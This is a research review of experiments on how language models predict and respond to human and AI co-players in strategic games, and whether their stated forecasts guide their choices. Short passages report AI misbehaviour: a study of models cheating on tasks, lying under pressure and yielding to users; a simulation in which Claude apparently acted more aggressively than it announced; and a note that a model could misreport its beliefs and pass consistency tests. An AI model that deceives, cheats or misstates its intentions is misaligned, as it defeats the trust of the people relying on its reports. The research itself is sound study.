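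But an advantage that comes from cooperators alone is hard to interpret without knowing how often a forecaster predicts cooperation. Suppose 70 out of 100 players cooperate. A forecaster who always predicts cooperation is right about 70 players, while a more suspicious one who correctly identifies 50 cooperators and 15 defectors is right about only 65. The first forecaster scores higher despite having learned nothing from the messages. Gonzalez-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the messages contain information that people fail to use. If GPT-5 also tends to expect cooperation, its mistakes would do harm in exactly the games where a partner has the most to gain by lying.

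### What training does to forecasts

Capraro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have become too optimistic about people during the part of its training that rewards answers human raters like. In March 2026, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart tested the effects of such training more broadly in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, comparing 120 pairs of open models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an "aligned" version that its developer had trained further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of.

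Shapira and colleagues tested models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, including bargaining, haggling over a price and a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each model the game so far and measured the probability it put on each possible next move, instead of having it write an answer. This avoids the usual problem of repetitive answers, because the probabilities show the model's uncertainty. The standard prompt put the model in the player's position, so strictly speaking it tested imitation rather than forecasting. The researchers also tried asking the models to forecast what a human would do, and the results in bargaining and haggling were almost the same.

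Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the combined results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and a second repeated game, base models won 81 to 13, although their advantage was fairly small. Aligned models did better in one-shot games, winning 57 to 14 overall and by the same margin in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. In bargaining, aligned models also predicted the first round better, by 61 to 32, but lost 82 to 4 on later rounds.

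Shapira and colleagues think the extra training teaches models how people ought to behave. Predicting that behaviour works for a first move, when people's choices are fairly close to the textbook answer, but works badly once players begin to hold grudges and return favours. A model might correctly predict how often strangers cooperate at first and still be quite wrong about what they do after a betrayal.

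This doesn't settle whether Capraro and colleagues are right about why GPT-4's predictions are too optimistic. If alignment training simply made models predict more kindness, the aligned versions should have done worse in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. They did better, and across all the one-shot games their predictions were also closer to the Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. But Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which ignores any constant error, so the aligned models could still have been too optimistic. If people cooperate 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in three games, a model that predicts 50, 70 and 90 per cent correlates perfectly with them but is 30 points too high every time.

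*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making* (2025) recorded more than 90,000 human choices in over 2,400 one-shot games with two players and two moves. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people better than the leading theories did. *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior*, a Princeton thesis from April 2026, asked 12 general-purpose language models to forecast what share of people would choose each move in the same collection of games. Larger models were generally more accurate, but none did as well as a version of level-k reasoning in which players sometimes make mistakes. Fine-tuning on the human data improved the forecasts of the four models that the thesis trained.

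## What models expect of AI co-players, and what those co-players do

Twelve of the models in the guessing game treated other AIs as game theorists and usually guessed 0 against them. That is a good guess only if nearly everybody else guesses 0 too. The same experiment recorded what 28 models guessed against other AIs, so we can check whether AIs guess 0 against each other.

### A guessing game among 28 models

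Kim never had the models play one another, but the published results include each model's average guess over 50 runs against "other AI models". These averages are enough to estimate what would win if all 28 models played in one group. The calculation isn't in Kim's paper:

1. The 28 average guesses add up to 241.67.
2. Dividing by 28 gives a group average of 8.63.
3. Two-thirds of 8.63 is 5.75.

The target would therefore be about 5.8, not 0. If every model played its average guess, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with 5.25. If every model played its median guess instead, the target would be 5.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win with 5. The 12 models that usually guess 0 would lose in both cases.

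Those 12 models were right that AIs guess lower than people. The AIs' average of 8.63 corresponds to about 4.3 steps of level-k reasoning, while the 36.7 that Nagel's students averaged is less than one step. But the 12 overestimated the difference. Some other models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, underestimated it, with implied predictions of 13.5 and 22.5.

The answer depends heavily on which models play. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku together account for 43 per cent of the total in step 1.

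| Group | Average guess | Winning number |
|---|---|---|
| All 28 models | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| The 21 that Kim counts as distinguishing humans from AIs | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| The 12 that usually guess 0 against AIs | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| The 7 that Kim leaves out of the 21 | 19.9 | 13.3 |

In the group of 12, guessing 0 is a reasonable choice because the others usually guess 0 too. The group includes small models such as GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite but not Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were among Anthropic's best models in October 2025, so it isn't simply a group of the strongest models. A group of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would average 3.2, for a target of 2.1. Even a model that expected only top competitors therefore had reason to guess slightly above 0.

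### Predicting other models from oneself

A model that doesn't know which AI it is facing could assume that the other AI will play as it would. Whether this works depends on how alike the models are.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, February 2026) compared four models with people in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They played against 15 simple bots, as 411 people had done in an earlier experiment. Some bots followed a fixed pattern and others adapted to the player's moves. In equilibrium, both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, but a player who does this can't exploit a predictable opponent.

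Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve computer programs, to find a short program for each kind of player that predicted the player's next move. They then tested how well each program predicted the other players' moves. They refitted the program's numerical settings to the new player's moves and measured the probability it gave to the moves that player made.

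The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models' moves very well, scoring at most 0.017 below the best program for each model (random guessing scores 0.333). The program for people predicted the language models significantly worse, and the models' programs were worse at predicting people. Unlike the other models' programs, the one for GPT OSS 120B failed to predict the other players, and that model's win rate fell as the games went on.

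The programs differ mainly in how they keep track of the opponent. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B count how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for the Gemini models also take the previous move into account, and GPT-5.1's program keeps an even more detailed record. If an opponent keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order, simple counts don't help predict the next move, because each move appears a third of the time. But a record of what follows each move shows that paper always comes after rock.

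A frontier model that predicted others from its own behaviour would therefore predict another frontier model from the same period fairly well, but people or GPT OSS 120B badly. The frontier models' rules are similar only in form, though, because Wang and colleagues refitted the numbers each time. Two models could both track what follows each move and still make different choices.

Using these rules against another frontier model is also a problem because all the programs treat the opponent as a level-0 player, who isn't trying to predict them in return. That assumption suits a bot with a fixed pattern, but another frontier model would adapt, and both the models and people won less often against bots that adapted. Wang and colleagues didn't have the models play one another, so we don't know how well they would cope.

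To predict others from itself, a model must also know how it behaves, and models seem to know surprisingly little about this. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to a user who disagrees. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated at only 0.27 with their own behaviour, and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Asking a model about "capable AI agents in general" worked as well as asking it about itself.

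Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but very little self-knowledge. They didn't test economic games, but if the same is true there, a model that predicts another AI will "play as I would" is probably relying on a general picture of AIs, which it also uses to describe itself.

Someone who knew how the average AI behaves could predict some of a particular model's behaviours much better than others. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation between situations was specific to each model. The share was about 4 per cent for which school and university subjects models did badly in, so the average would predict this quite well. It was about 97 per cent for when models broke the rules they had to follow as agents, which the average would hardly predict at all.

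Some models act on the expectation that a similar co-player will choose as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found that six of nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma as the similarity score in the prompt rose from 0 to 100 per cent.

### Fifty copies of GPT-5

Predicting AIs should be easiest when they are all the same model. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with 50 GPT-5 agents in a game with network effects, where taking part is worth more when more agents take part.

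They explain the game with six scholars deciding whether to attend a conference. A scholar's payoff for attending is

own value + β × number of other attendees − price,

where β is the strength of the network effect. The scholars value the trip itself at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the price is 4.4 and β is 0.5. If everyone expects an empty conference, only scholars 5 and 6 go. If everyone expects those two, scholar 4 goes as well, and if everyone expects those three, so does scholar 3. Scholar 2 would still lose 0.4 by joining the other four, so the process stops there. Four attendees is the equilibrium, because it is the expectation that comes true when everyone acts on it.

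The experiment's 50 agents had values from 0 to 49, and each predicted how many agents would take part at a given price. Liu and colleagues chose prices for which the equilibrium was 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 participants. Without any record of earlier rounds, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. Their predictions typically missed the equilibrium by 6.7 participants when β was 0.25 and by 14.0 when it was 0.75. The agents also disagreed with one another, although they were all the same model.

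Agents would produce this pattern if they stopped after a few steps of reasoning. Suppose β is 0.75 and an agent first assumes that half the group, 25 agents, will take part. At the price where the equilibrium is 40, its first step gives 28 participants and its second gives 31. At the price where the equilibrium is 10, the two steps give 21 and then 18. When β is 0.25 and the equilibrium is 40, two steps take the forecast from 25 to 39, so stopping early matters much less. Liu and colleagues don't test this explanation. Some of the pattern is also unavoidable, because a forecast can't be too high when the equilibrium is 50 or too low when it is 0.

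However, a fair test of how well the agents predicted one another would compare their forecasts with actual turnout, not with the equilibrium. If all 50 agents expect N participants and act on it, about 50 − price + βN of them take part. So if they all forecast d fewer participants than the equilibrium, turnout falls only βd below the equilibrium, and their forecasts miss actual turnout by (1 − β)d. A shared error of 14 when β is 0.75 would put their forecasts only 3.5 away from actual turnout, while a shared error of 6.7 when β is 0.25 would put them 5 away. The agents may therefore have predicted one another better when β was 0.75, even though their forecasts were further from the equilibrium. This is only an illustration, because the real errors weren't all shared.

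The agents also seem to have based their predictions about others partly on themselves. Agents whose own value was higher expected more participants, even though all were forecasting the same total. If an agent didn't know how values were spread across the group, its own value was useful evidence about the others, but if it did know, relying on its own value was a mistake.

Seeing past rounds made the predictions more accurate. When the price had moved steadily in one direction, the agents shown the most rounds had typical errors of 2.2 to 5.2 participants. When the price had swung up and down, their errors were still 4.3 to 13.9. Liu and colleagues don't mention telling GPT-5 what kind of players the others were, so it may not have treated them as AIs.

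### Cooperators and free riders

Models differ most when a game involves cooperation. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, August 2026) reported how six models played a shared-pot game like Teo's. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round, and each token put in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to every player, so a self-interested player again contributes nothing in a single round.

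In the simplest version, every group had five copies of one model, with no communication between them. Seyedin and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating in any round where it contributed anything. They ran this version in two experiments, and the table gives the cooperation rate from each.

| Model | Cooperation, first experiment | Average contribution, first experiment | Cooperation, second experiment |
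|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 10.0 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 12.0 | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64% | 8.4 | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 16% | 1.5 | 4.5% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The expectation that AIs play like game theorists is right for Qwen, nearly right for Grok and completely wrong for Claude and GPT-4o. For Gemini and DeepSeek, knowing the model isn't enough to predict how they will play, since Gemini's rate changed by 40.5 points and DeepSeek's by 33 between two experiments with the same conditions. Seyedin and colleagues ran only a few games per condition and warn that their figures are rough.

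How much a model cooperates also depends on the other players. When one Qwen agent joined four Claude agents and they could send messages, the group cooperated in 99.5 per cent of cases. In mixed groups that included Qwen and Grok but had nobody to punish free riders, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that what agents believe about each other never mattered. They tested this by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the other players were all AIs, all humans, a mixture or unknown, but they didn't ask the agents what they believed. Five of the six models cooperated 96 to 100 per cent of the time in every version. Qwen ranged from 88.5 per cent with unknown players to 96.5 per cent with humans. Telling the agents which models they were playing with also changed nothing.

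This is weak evidence that expectations don't matter. The agents in these tests could talk to each other and elect a manager who punished and rewarded them, so nearly all of them were already cooperating, and expecting more cooperation from others could hardly have raised the rate. The measure also ignores how much an agent gives, so a player who cut its contribution from 20 tokens to 1 would still count as cooperating. It would have been much better to vary the label in the simplest version of the game, where cooperation ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. And since nobody asked the agents what they expected, we can't compare their beliefs with those rates, or even tell whether the added sentence changed their beliefs.

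A player's result depends partly on which AI it faces. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) paired 15 models with one another in several games. Claude 4.5 Opus was the best partner for 12 of them, and Grok 4.1 Fast was the worst for 14. Most of what the models lost by playing others instead of copies of themselves came from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a cooperator can meet a defector.

### A guess about which model it is

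A prediction about an unidentified AI is partly a guess about which model it is. The chance that it will cooperate is the average of the possible models' cooperation rates, weighted by how likely the co-player is to be each model. If the six models in Seyedin and colleagues' first experiment are equally likely, that chance is 63 per cent. This is the best single forecast, but it differs from a model's actual rate by 36 points on average, and only DeepSeek cooperated at a rate close to it.

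A little evidence of how a co-player behaves helps far more in predicting its next move than the label "AI" does. Suppose each model contributes at its own fixed rate in every round. If an unidentified AI contributes in the first round, it is probably Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini, and the chance that it contributes in the next round rises from 63 to 89 per cent. If it gives nothing in the first round, that chance falls to 18 per cent.

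Models can learn about each other in this way, at least while conditions stay the same. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Both sides moved at the same time, and each predicted the other's move before choosing its own. The prompts presented the opponent as a head of state, not an AI, so the models based these predictions on the opponent's record and the scenario rather than on ideas about AIs.

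Payne scored the moves from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

| Forecaster | Average error | Tendency | Forecasts within 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 51% |

An error of 85 points is less than one step between 250 and 950, where neighbouring options are 100 to 150 points apart, but it covers most of the range of conventional warfare, which ends at 100. Some error was unavoidable because the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level move with a more extreme one by accident.

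The models had similar records to go on, but GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression and Gemini overestimated it. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 sometimes assumed that others played the way it did. Claude often acted more aggressively than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control. Payne argues that Claude did this deliberately, and that GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it announced, failed to consider that possibility.

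The worst forecasts came when an opponent's situation changed. GPT-5.2's highest move was typically 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, in games without a deadline, and 900 in games with one. The deadline games also had different storylines, which may explain some of the change. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces on the last turn. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Even if Gemini had known that its opponent was GPT-5.2, it would also have needed to know how GPT-5.2 behaves when time is running out to avoid this mistake.

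## Whether models act on the predictions they state

A prediction can be accurate without affecting what a player does. In Payne's simulated crises, each model forecast its rival's move before choosing its own, but the forecast may have had little influence on the choice. Researchers test for such influence by asking a model for both a prediction and an action, then checking whether the two are consistent.

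A player's action is consistent if it is a best response to the prediction the player stated. The simplest measure of consistency is agreement, the share of a player's actions that are consistent. To calculate it, researchers have to assume the player's preferences, as they do for implied predictions. A generous player, as GPT-4o may have been in Lu and colleagues' games, can fail a test that assumes selfishness even if it acts on its predictions.

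### Agreement by luck

Agreement can also be high by chance. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a self-interested player should hunt stag if it thinks the partner is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Suppose a player meets ten partners and predicts a likelihood above 75 per cent for six of them and below 75 per cent for the other four. The table shows four ways of playing with these predictions.

| How the player chooses | Stag hunts in the 6 games where stag is best | Stag hunts in the 4 games where hare is best | Agreement | Agreement after shuffling |
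|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows its predictions | 6 | 0 | 100% | 52% |
| Mostly follows its predictions | 5 | 2 | 70% | 54% |
| Always hunts stag | 6 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Tosses a coin | 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% |

To get the last column, we pair each action with the prediction from a randomly chosen game out of the ten. Any agreement that remains after this shuffling comes from how often the player hunts stag, not from matching its action to its prediction about the partner. The player who always hunts stag does 10 points better than the coin, but shuffling doesn't change its score, so its agreement is no evidence that it uses its predictions. For the player who mostly follows its predictions, shuffling lowers agreement by 16 points, and this drop is evidence that it acts on them.

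The Prisoner's Dilemma is an extreme case. A self-interested player who always defects has 100 per cent agreement, 50 points above a coin toss, because defecting is the best response to every prediction. Agreement stays at 100 per cent after shuffling. A good test therefore needs a game in which the best response depends on the prediction, and a player whose actions vary. Having many possible actions also helps, because a random choice is then less likely to be the best response.

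### How consistent people are

People also often fail to act on the predictions they state. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 one-shot games with three actions for each player and predict what their opponents would do. On average, people failed to choose the best response to their own predictions in almost half the games, compared with about two-thirds for someone choosing at random. People seemed to think harder about the opponent's incentives when they made predictions than when they chose their own actions.

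*Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) found more consistency. In ten games of the same size, about 67 per cent of actions were best responses to the player's stated prediction. A model that reaches 60 per cent in games like these is therefore about as consistent as people. The figure can be much lower when players have more actions to choose from, as it was for Barak and Costa-Gomes's students in the two-player guessing game.

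### Tests that don't assume a preference

In February 2026, Yamin and colleagues proposed two tests of whether the probability a model states could be the one it uses to make decisions. Neither test requires researchers to know the model's goals. The team tried the tests on medical diagnosis, where the unknown is a patient's condition rather than a co-player's move.

The sufficiency test checks whether the stated probability includes all the information the model used to make its decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of heart disease, then diagnoses 40 as ill and 60 as healthy. If the model has no other information, about 30 per cent of each group should be ill. But if 20 of the 40 and only 10 of the 60 are ill, the model's decisions must reflect information that its stated probability leaves out.

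The monotonicity test checks whether a model's decisions change sensibly as its stated probability rises. If a model could only diagnose a patient as ill or healthy, then to pass it would have to diagnose illness more often as its stated probability of illness rose. Yamin and colleagues also let models decline to decide. They sorted the cases into five groups by stated probability and checked whether any set of values for the three actions could explain how decisions changed from group to group.

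They proved that a model passes both tests exactly when some roughly rational decision maker, whose choices may be somewhat random, could hold the stated probabilities and act as the model does. Passing doesn't prove that the model holds those probabilities, since a model that deliberately misreported them could still pass.

The four tasks were diagnosing structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The first two used real patient records, and the other two used statistical models built by a pediatrician. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, five times each.

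All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match the true rates of illness didn't help, so overconfidence or underconfidence alone doesn't explain the failures.

To measure the failures, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict each patient's condition, first from the model's stated probability alone, then from that probability and the model's decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the program's error, averaged over the four tasks, and on how many tasks each model clearly passed the monotonicity test.

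| Model | Reduction in error from adding the decision | Clear passes on the monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 of 4 |

The reduction in error was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations, including all four models on heart disease. It was largest for Llama on diabetes, at about 30 per cent. In most of the other combinations, the stated probability left out little relevant information.

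The monotonicity results were better. Nine combinations clearly passed, and six more were consistent with decisions that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move at all. Only Llama on fever clearly failed. No model clearly passed on diabetes.

Some of the sufficiency failures may come from asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. If the stated probability varies randomly between conversations, the decision can add information just because each stated number is imprecise.

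They checked the stated probabilities in two other ways. In one, they asked for each probability again and told the model how they would score its accuracy. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as little as repeating the question did, but it changed Llama's much more.

In the other, they checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a fifth of patients have some further symptom, and the chance of illness is 50 per cent with it and 10 per cent without. If we don't know whether a patient has the symptom, their chance of illness should be 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 per cent. The models' answers usually departed from this rule much more than those of a simple program trained on the true rates. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well here, so a model can act on probabilities that are inconsistent with each other.

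Researchers could use the same tests in a game, with the co-player's move in place of the illness. A model might state a 60 per cent chance of cooperation for every co-player, but cooperate mostly with the ones who go on to cooperate. Its stated predictions would then leave out information that affects its choices, whether the model was selfish or generous.

### Games with a different action for each depth

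If several predictions lead to the same action, a match between prediction and action is weak evidence that the model acted on the prediction. Zhang and Sarkar give the example of two players who each claim some of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some of the items, and a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player best-responds to the level-1 player by claiming the same items as the level-0 player, so an observer can't tell from the claim whether the player reasoned two steps or none.

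Their August 2026 study therefore used only games in which each depth of reasoning leads to a different action, at least up to depth 9. In one game, two players each pick a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that many points. A player gets a bonus of 24 points for picking exactly 2 less than the opponent, or 8 for picking exactly 1 less. Against an opponent who picks 60, the best response is 58, which earns 82 points, while 59 earns 67 and 70 earns 70.

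A random choice would match that best response one time in 21. In the study's other games (an auction, a bargaining game and the five-player ring), the chance is between one in 20 and one in 11, so very little of any agreement is due to luck.

Claude Opus 4.8 read the rules and each model's written reasoning, but not its action, and extracted the model's prediction of the number its opponent would pick. A program then calculated the best response to that number and compared it with the model's action.

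When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the depth of a model's reasoning almost matched the depth of its action at every level from 1 to 10. This was true even of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least accurate of the four models. Its individual reasoning steps were usually right, but against deeper opponents it typically took too few, predicting an action one level too shallow and then best-responding to that prediction.

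Predictions and actions matched less well when the models had to work out the opponent's depth from its past moves. They matched closely at all but the lowest and highest depths when those moves were more regular, but often didn't match at any depth when the moves were very random.

One of these mismatches may be reasonable play. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, the models identified the deepest opponent almost exactly. The best response to its usual pick, 52, is 50, but the models picked 70 in 64 of 80 trials. The formula that generated the opponent's moves gives 52 only about 76 per cent of the time, so picking 50 earns about 50 + 0.76 × 24 = 68 points on average, while picking 70 earns 70 points for certain. A model that allowed for this randomness had good reason to pick 70 over 50.

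The other mismatch came with level-0 opponents, where the models went several steps past the action that the study counted as correct. The study counted 68 as correct, but these opponents' past moves were random numbers, and the best response to a random number in the same game is 70. Neither case is strong evidence that the models ignored their predictions.

The rest of the study probably overestimates how closely models' actions match their predictions. Zhang and Sarkar left out trials in which they couldn't match the prediction or the action to a single depth, and confused reasoning is more likely to produce such trials. The prediction and the action also came from the same piece of reasoning, so a model that had written "they will pick 60, so I should pick 58" only had to submit 58.

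### Asking for the prediction separately

Consistency was much lower in a November 2026 study that collected the prediction and the action separately. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small open models (versions of Qwen, OLMo and Mistral with 12 to 14 billion parameters) play five games with hidden information, including simple forms of poker and Liar's Dice. After each action, they used a separate request to ask the model what the opponent was hiding, such as which card the opponent held. This request didn't include the action the model had just taken.

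In these zero-sum games, one player's gain is the other's loss, so generosity is less of a problem than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kingston and colleagues calculated the best response to each stated prediction, assuming that play after that action followed an equilibrium. They also calculated that a random action would be a best response 50 per cent of the time in Kuhn poker, a three-card game in which a player always has two options, and 12 per cent of the time in Liar's Dice, where a player can have up to 12.

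Agreement above the chance level doesn't always mean that a model acted on its predictions. In Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, Mistral's agreement was 55 per cent, compared with a chance level of 48. But Mistral always chose the same action when it had the same options, whatever its cards were, so the 7-point margin can't be evidence that it acted on its predictions.

Kingston and colleagues therefore also looked only at pairings of game and opponent in which the model's actions mostly varied with the situation. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, agreement in these pairings was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above chance for Mistral and 0.04 below chance for OLMo. These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because they come from different games. Mistral's figure comes only from Kuhn poker and OLMo's only from Liar's Dice, while Qwen's covers both games and Leduc poker.

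The prompts may partly explain why the margins are small. The model had to assume an opponent that nobody could exploit when making a prediction, but the prompt for an action didn't describe the opponent. A model could have assumed a different opponent for each prompt and answered both sensibly. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects also seemed to see the game differently when predicting than when choosing.

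On average, the models' predictions were further from the probabilities that would be correct against an equilibrium opponent than if the models had ignored everything that happened in the game. So acting on them more faithfully wouldn't necessarily have helped the models win.

### Knowing what the other side wants

A language model may not be able to use information about a co-player's priorities, even though it should help in a negotiation. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) reports an experiment in which two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated over a car, and a repeat of it with DeepSeek-R1. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. In some negotiations, one or both received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

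Some agents had a list of the other side's priorities in their prompt, so it isn't surprising that they described those priorities well in their reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, they were right about 70 per cent of the time, although sellers were slower to mention what buyers wanted.

The table shows how well each side did, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the best possible deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations.

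| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that sellers benefited from knowing what buyers wanted. They tended to offer buyers those things without getting enough in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

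Cosentino and colleagues then told both agents to plan a trade before each offer, naming something to give up and something to ask for. When both sides were informed, this instruction raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13 to 20 per cent and didn't make the deals more efficient.

These results show that a model's correct description of what a co-player wants is poor evidence that the model will use that knowledge to its own advantage. They don't show that the sellers ignored a prediction. Knowing that a buyer wants a long warranty isn't the same as predicting how much the buyer will pay for it, and Cosentino and colleagues didn't calculate a best response to any offer. The sellers may also have preferred to be accommodating, as GPT-4o seemed to in Lu and colleagues' games.

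### Predicting how a character will play

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (July 2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B predict how much money various people would send in a trust game, then play the sender in the role of 50 such people. The models predicted the characters' own choices, not what receivers would return, so there was no best response to calculate.

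The researchers compared the rankings each model predicted with the rankings its characters produced. For example, if a model predicted that open-minded people would send more than others, they checked whether its open-minded characters did. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed. When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation over nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller one.

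Luck can also produce a perfect score. One of the nine traits was US citizenship, which gives only two groups to rank, so the correlation has to be 1 or −1 and a random guess is perfect half the time. For openness, which has more than two levels, all three models correctly predicted the order of the amounts but greatly overestimated how much openness would affect them.

Explaining the rules of the trust game before asking for a prediction didn't improve the match. Gemma's median correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.40 when the researchers explained the rules and asked it to rank people by how trusting they were.

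The models also predicted their own characters' choices over six rounds against receivers that always returned $1, $3 or $5. In most cases, these predictions became less accurate in later rounds. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models have little knowledge of their own behaviour. The result doesn't show whether models send more when they predict a generous receiver.

### Trusting humans but betting on algorithms

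None of these experiments compared human with AI co-players. The closest evidence comes from a February 2026 paper by Bo and colleagues, which compared models' stated trust in human experts and algorithms with the models' choice of which to bet on. The expert and the algorithm only made predictions and had nothing to gain from the model's choice, so this wasn't a game between players.

The eight models from mid-2024 rated humans as more trustworthy than algorithms but mostly bet on the algorithms. On the six tasks in both tests, all eight favoured the human more often in their ratings than in their bets, from 1.3 times as often for Claude 3 Sonnet to 8.5 times as often for Claude 3 Haiku.

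The models saw past predictions only when they bet, so a model could reasonably trust doctors more in general and still bet on an algorithm with a better record. But in half of the bets, the human had the better record, which gave a model that trusted humans more a second reason to bet on the human.

Bo and colleagues' regressions estimate how often models bet on the better predictor in a typical task. The table shows these estimates, converted to percentages, separately for the smaller and larger models in each family.

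| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models from 2024 usually bet against the human even when both their own ratings and the evidence favoured the human. They chose correctly much more often when the algorithm was better, so misreading the records can't fully explain their bets. When Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second algorithm, the models had no consistent preference between the two. The "human" label must therefore have shifted the bets in the opposite direction from the ratings.

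Among the newer models, the remaining advantage for algorithms was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.06). These models favoured algorithms more often in their ratings than in their bets, the reverse of the 2024 result.

This new gap isn't evidence that the models failed to act on what they stated. The human and the algorithm were each better in half of the bets, so a model that always followed the records would bet on each one equally often, whatever it thought of humans and algorithms in general. Likewise, a model that has seen a co-player's past moves in a game could be right to ignore what it would otherwise predict from the partner label.

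## Whether changing a model's prediction changes its choice

A model can state a prediction and choose the best response to it without having used the prediction to choose. Suppose a prompt for the stag hunt says that the partner is a human. The word "human" could make the model predict that the partner will hunt stag and, separately, make the model hunt stag because it tends to cooperate with people. The prediction and the choice would then match although neither caused the other. The model might also choose stag first and then predict that the partner will do the same, to justify the choice. A high consistency score can't rule out either possibility.

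A causal test changes the prediction, holds the rest of the game fixed and checks whether the choice changes. Researchers have tried to do this by altering a model's activations, writing a prediction into the prompt or asking the model to predict before it chooses.

### Predictions read from activations

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, April 2026, since revised) applies the first two methods to three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT OSS 20B. In the main experiment, the model played a game with two actions, A and B, and randomly drawn payoffs. Its opponent, called only "Player 1", chose A with a fixed probability. The prompt contained the payoffs, up to 30 past rounds, and an instruction to answer with only a single letter.

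The researchers trained probes to recover the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations just before it answered, and also asked the model to state these probabilities. They did the same for hidden facts in a form of poker and in The Chameleon, a game in which players try to work out which of them doesn't know a secret word. The predictions recovered from the activations were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five things tested. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers used a cruder readout instead of a trained probe.

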